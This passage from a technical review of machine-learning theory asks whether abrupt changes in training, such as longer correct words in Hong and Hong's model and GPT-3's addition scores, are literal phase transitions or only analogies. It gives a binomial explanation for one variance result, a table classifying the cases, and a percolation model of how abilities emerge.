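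Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, several measures changed together, although the loss stayed smooth. The average length of the correct words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong divided the output into groups of 21 words and compared the counts of correct words per group with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. The ratio of variance to mean started near 1 for correct words and later fell below it, while for incorrect words it started below 1 and rose towards it. They take this reversal as a sign that the model had reorganised.

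Most of the reversal has a much simpler explanation. Each group has exactly 21 words, so if each word is independently correct with probability p, the counts follow a binomial distribution. The ratio is then 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As the model improves from mostly wrong to mostly right, however gradually, the ratio for correct words falls from near 1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises towards 1. This does not explain why the ratio for correct words briefly turned back towards 1, but a temporary rise in errors would have that effect.

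The claim also does not meet the strict definition. Hong and Hong trained only one size of model and left finite-size scaling to future work, so they have no evidence that the change becomes sharper in larger models. They argue that several measures changing together rules out an artefact of any one metric, but all the measures come from the same generated words, and two come from the same counts. The results show that the model learned to spell longer words over a fairly short part of training, which is a phase transition only in the loose sense.

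### Literal uses and analogies

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the term "phase transition" as qualitative unless a researcher specifies an order parameter and a limit of growing size. By that standard, some of the simplified theories describe literal phase transitions, but the term is an analogy almost everywhere else.

| Change | Control parameter | Status of "phase transition" |
|---|---|---|
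| Specialisation in Catteau and colleagues' attention layer | Examples per dimension | Literal, if replica symmetry holds |
| Copying with softmax in Lavie and colleagues' theory | Number of training sequences | Literal, within the theory's approximations |
| Final shift to copying with linear attention | Number of training sequences | Not a phase transition but a crossover |
| Separation of heads in Sagitova and colleagues' theory | Rescaled training time | Conjectured |
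| Grammatical heads in BERT-Small | Amount of text | Analogy that further experiments could test |
| Induction heads in language models | Training time | Analogy, with a theory of one part of the circuit |
| Longer words in Hong and Hong's model | Training time | Analogy |
| GPT-3's addition scores | Model size | Analogy |

The strict definition does not yet apply to the last case, GPT-3's addition curve. Physicists hold the temperature fixed while they let the number of molecules go to infinity. On the addition curve, the number of parameters is both the control parameter and the size of the system, so one cannot be held fixed while the other grows. To apply the definition, one would need a different control parameter, such as the number of training tokens per parameter, and ask whether addition appears at a critical value of it as models grow. That ratio is a poor candidate because it falls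 from about 45 in the 6.7-billion-parameter model to 1.7 in the 175-billion-parameter one, while the addition score rises from about 1% to 80%.

Strict theories exist for a few simple abilities. Hong and Hong describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that treats grokking as a first-order transition, in which a two-layer network switches from memorising its training problems to following the rule for modular addition. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes another theory, in which a model with linear attention learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. A model trained on too few different problems memorises them, while one trained on enough can solve new ones. The theory has a proper limit, in which the number of different problems and the length of the input grow in proportion to the problems' dimension, and the number of training examples grows with the square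 of that dimension.

The same monograph describes a more ambitious idea based on percolation, the study of when scattered links join up into a large network. The items are regularities that a model has learned, the links join regularities that can be combined, and an ability appears when enough of them are connected. In the simplest random network, where each item has c links on average, the share S of items in the largest cluster satisfies

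S = 1 − e^(−cS)

In an infinite network, S is zero until c reaches 1, then rises to 18% at c = 1.1 and 58% at c = 1.5. This is a true second-order transition, and it would explain why an ability that depends on many smaller skills can stay absent while those skills accumulate. But to apply it to three-digit addition in GPT-3, someone would have to identify the regularities the model needs, measure how they are linked, and show that c reaches 1 at about 13 billion parameters. Nobody has done this for any of the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list.
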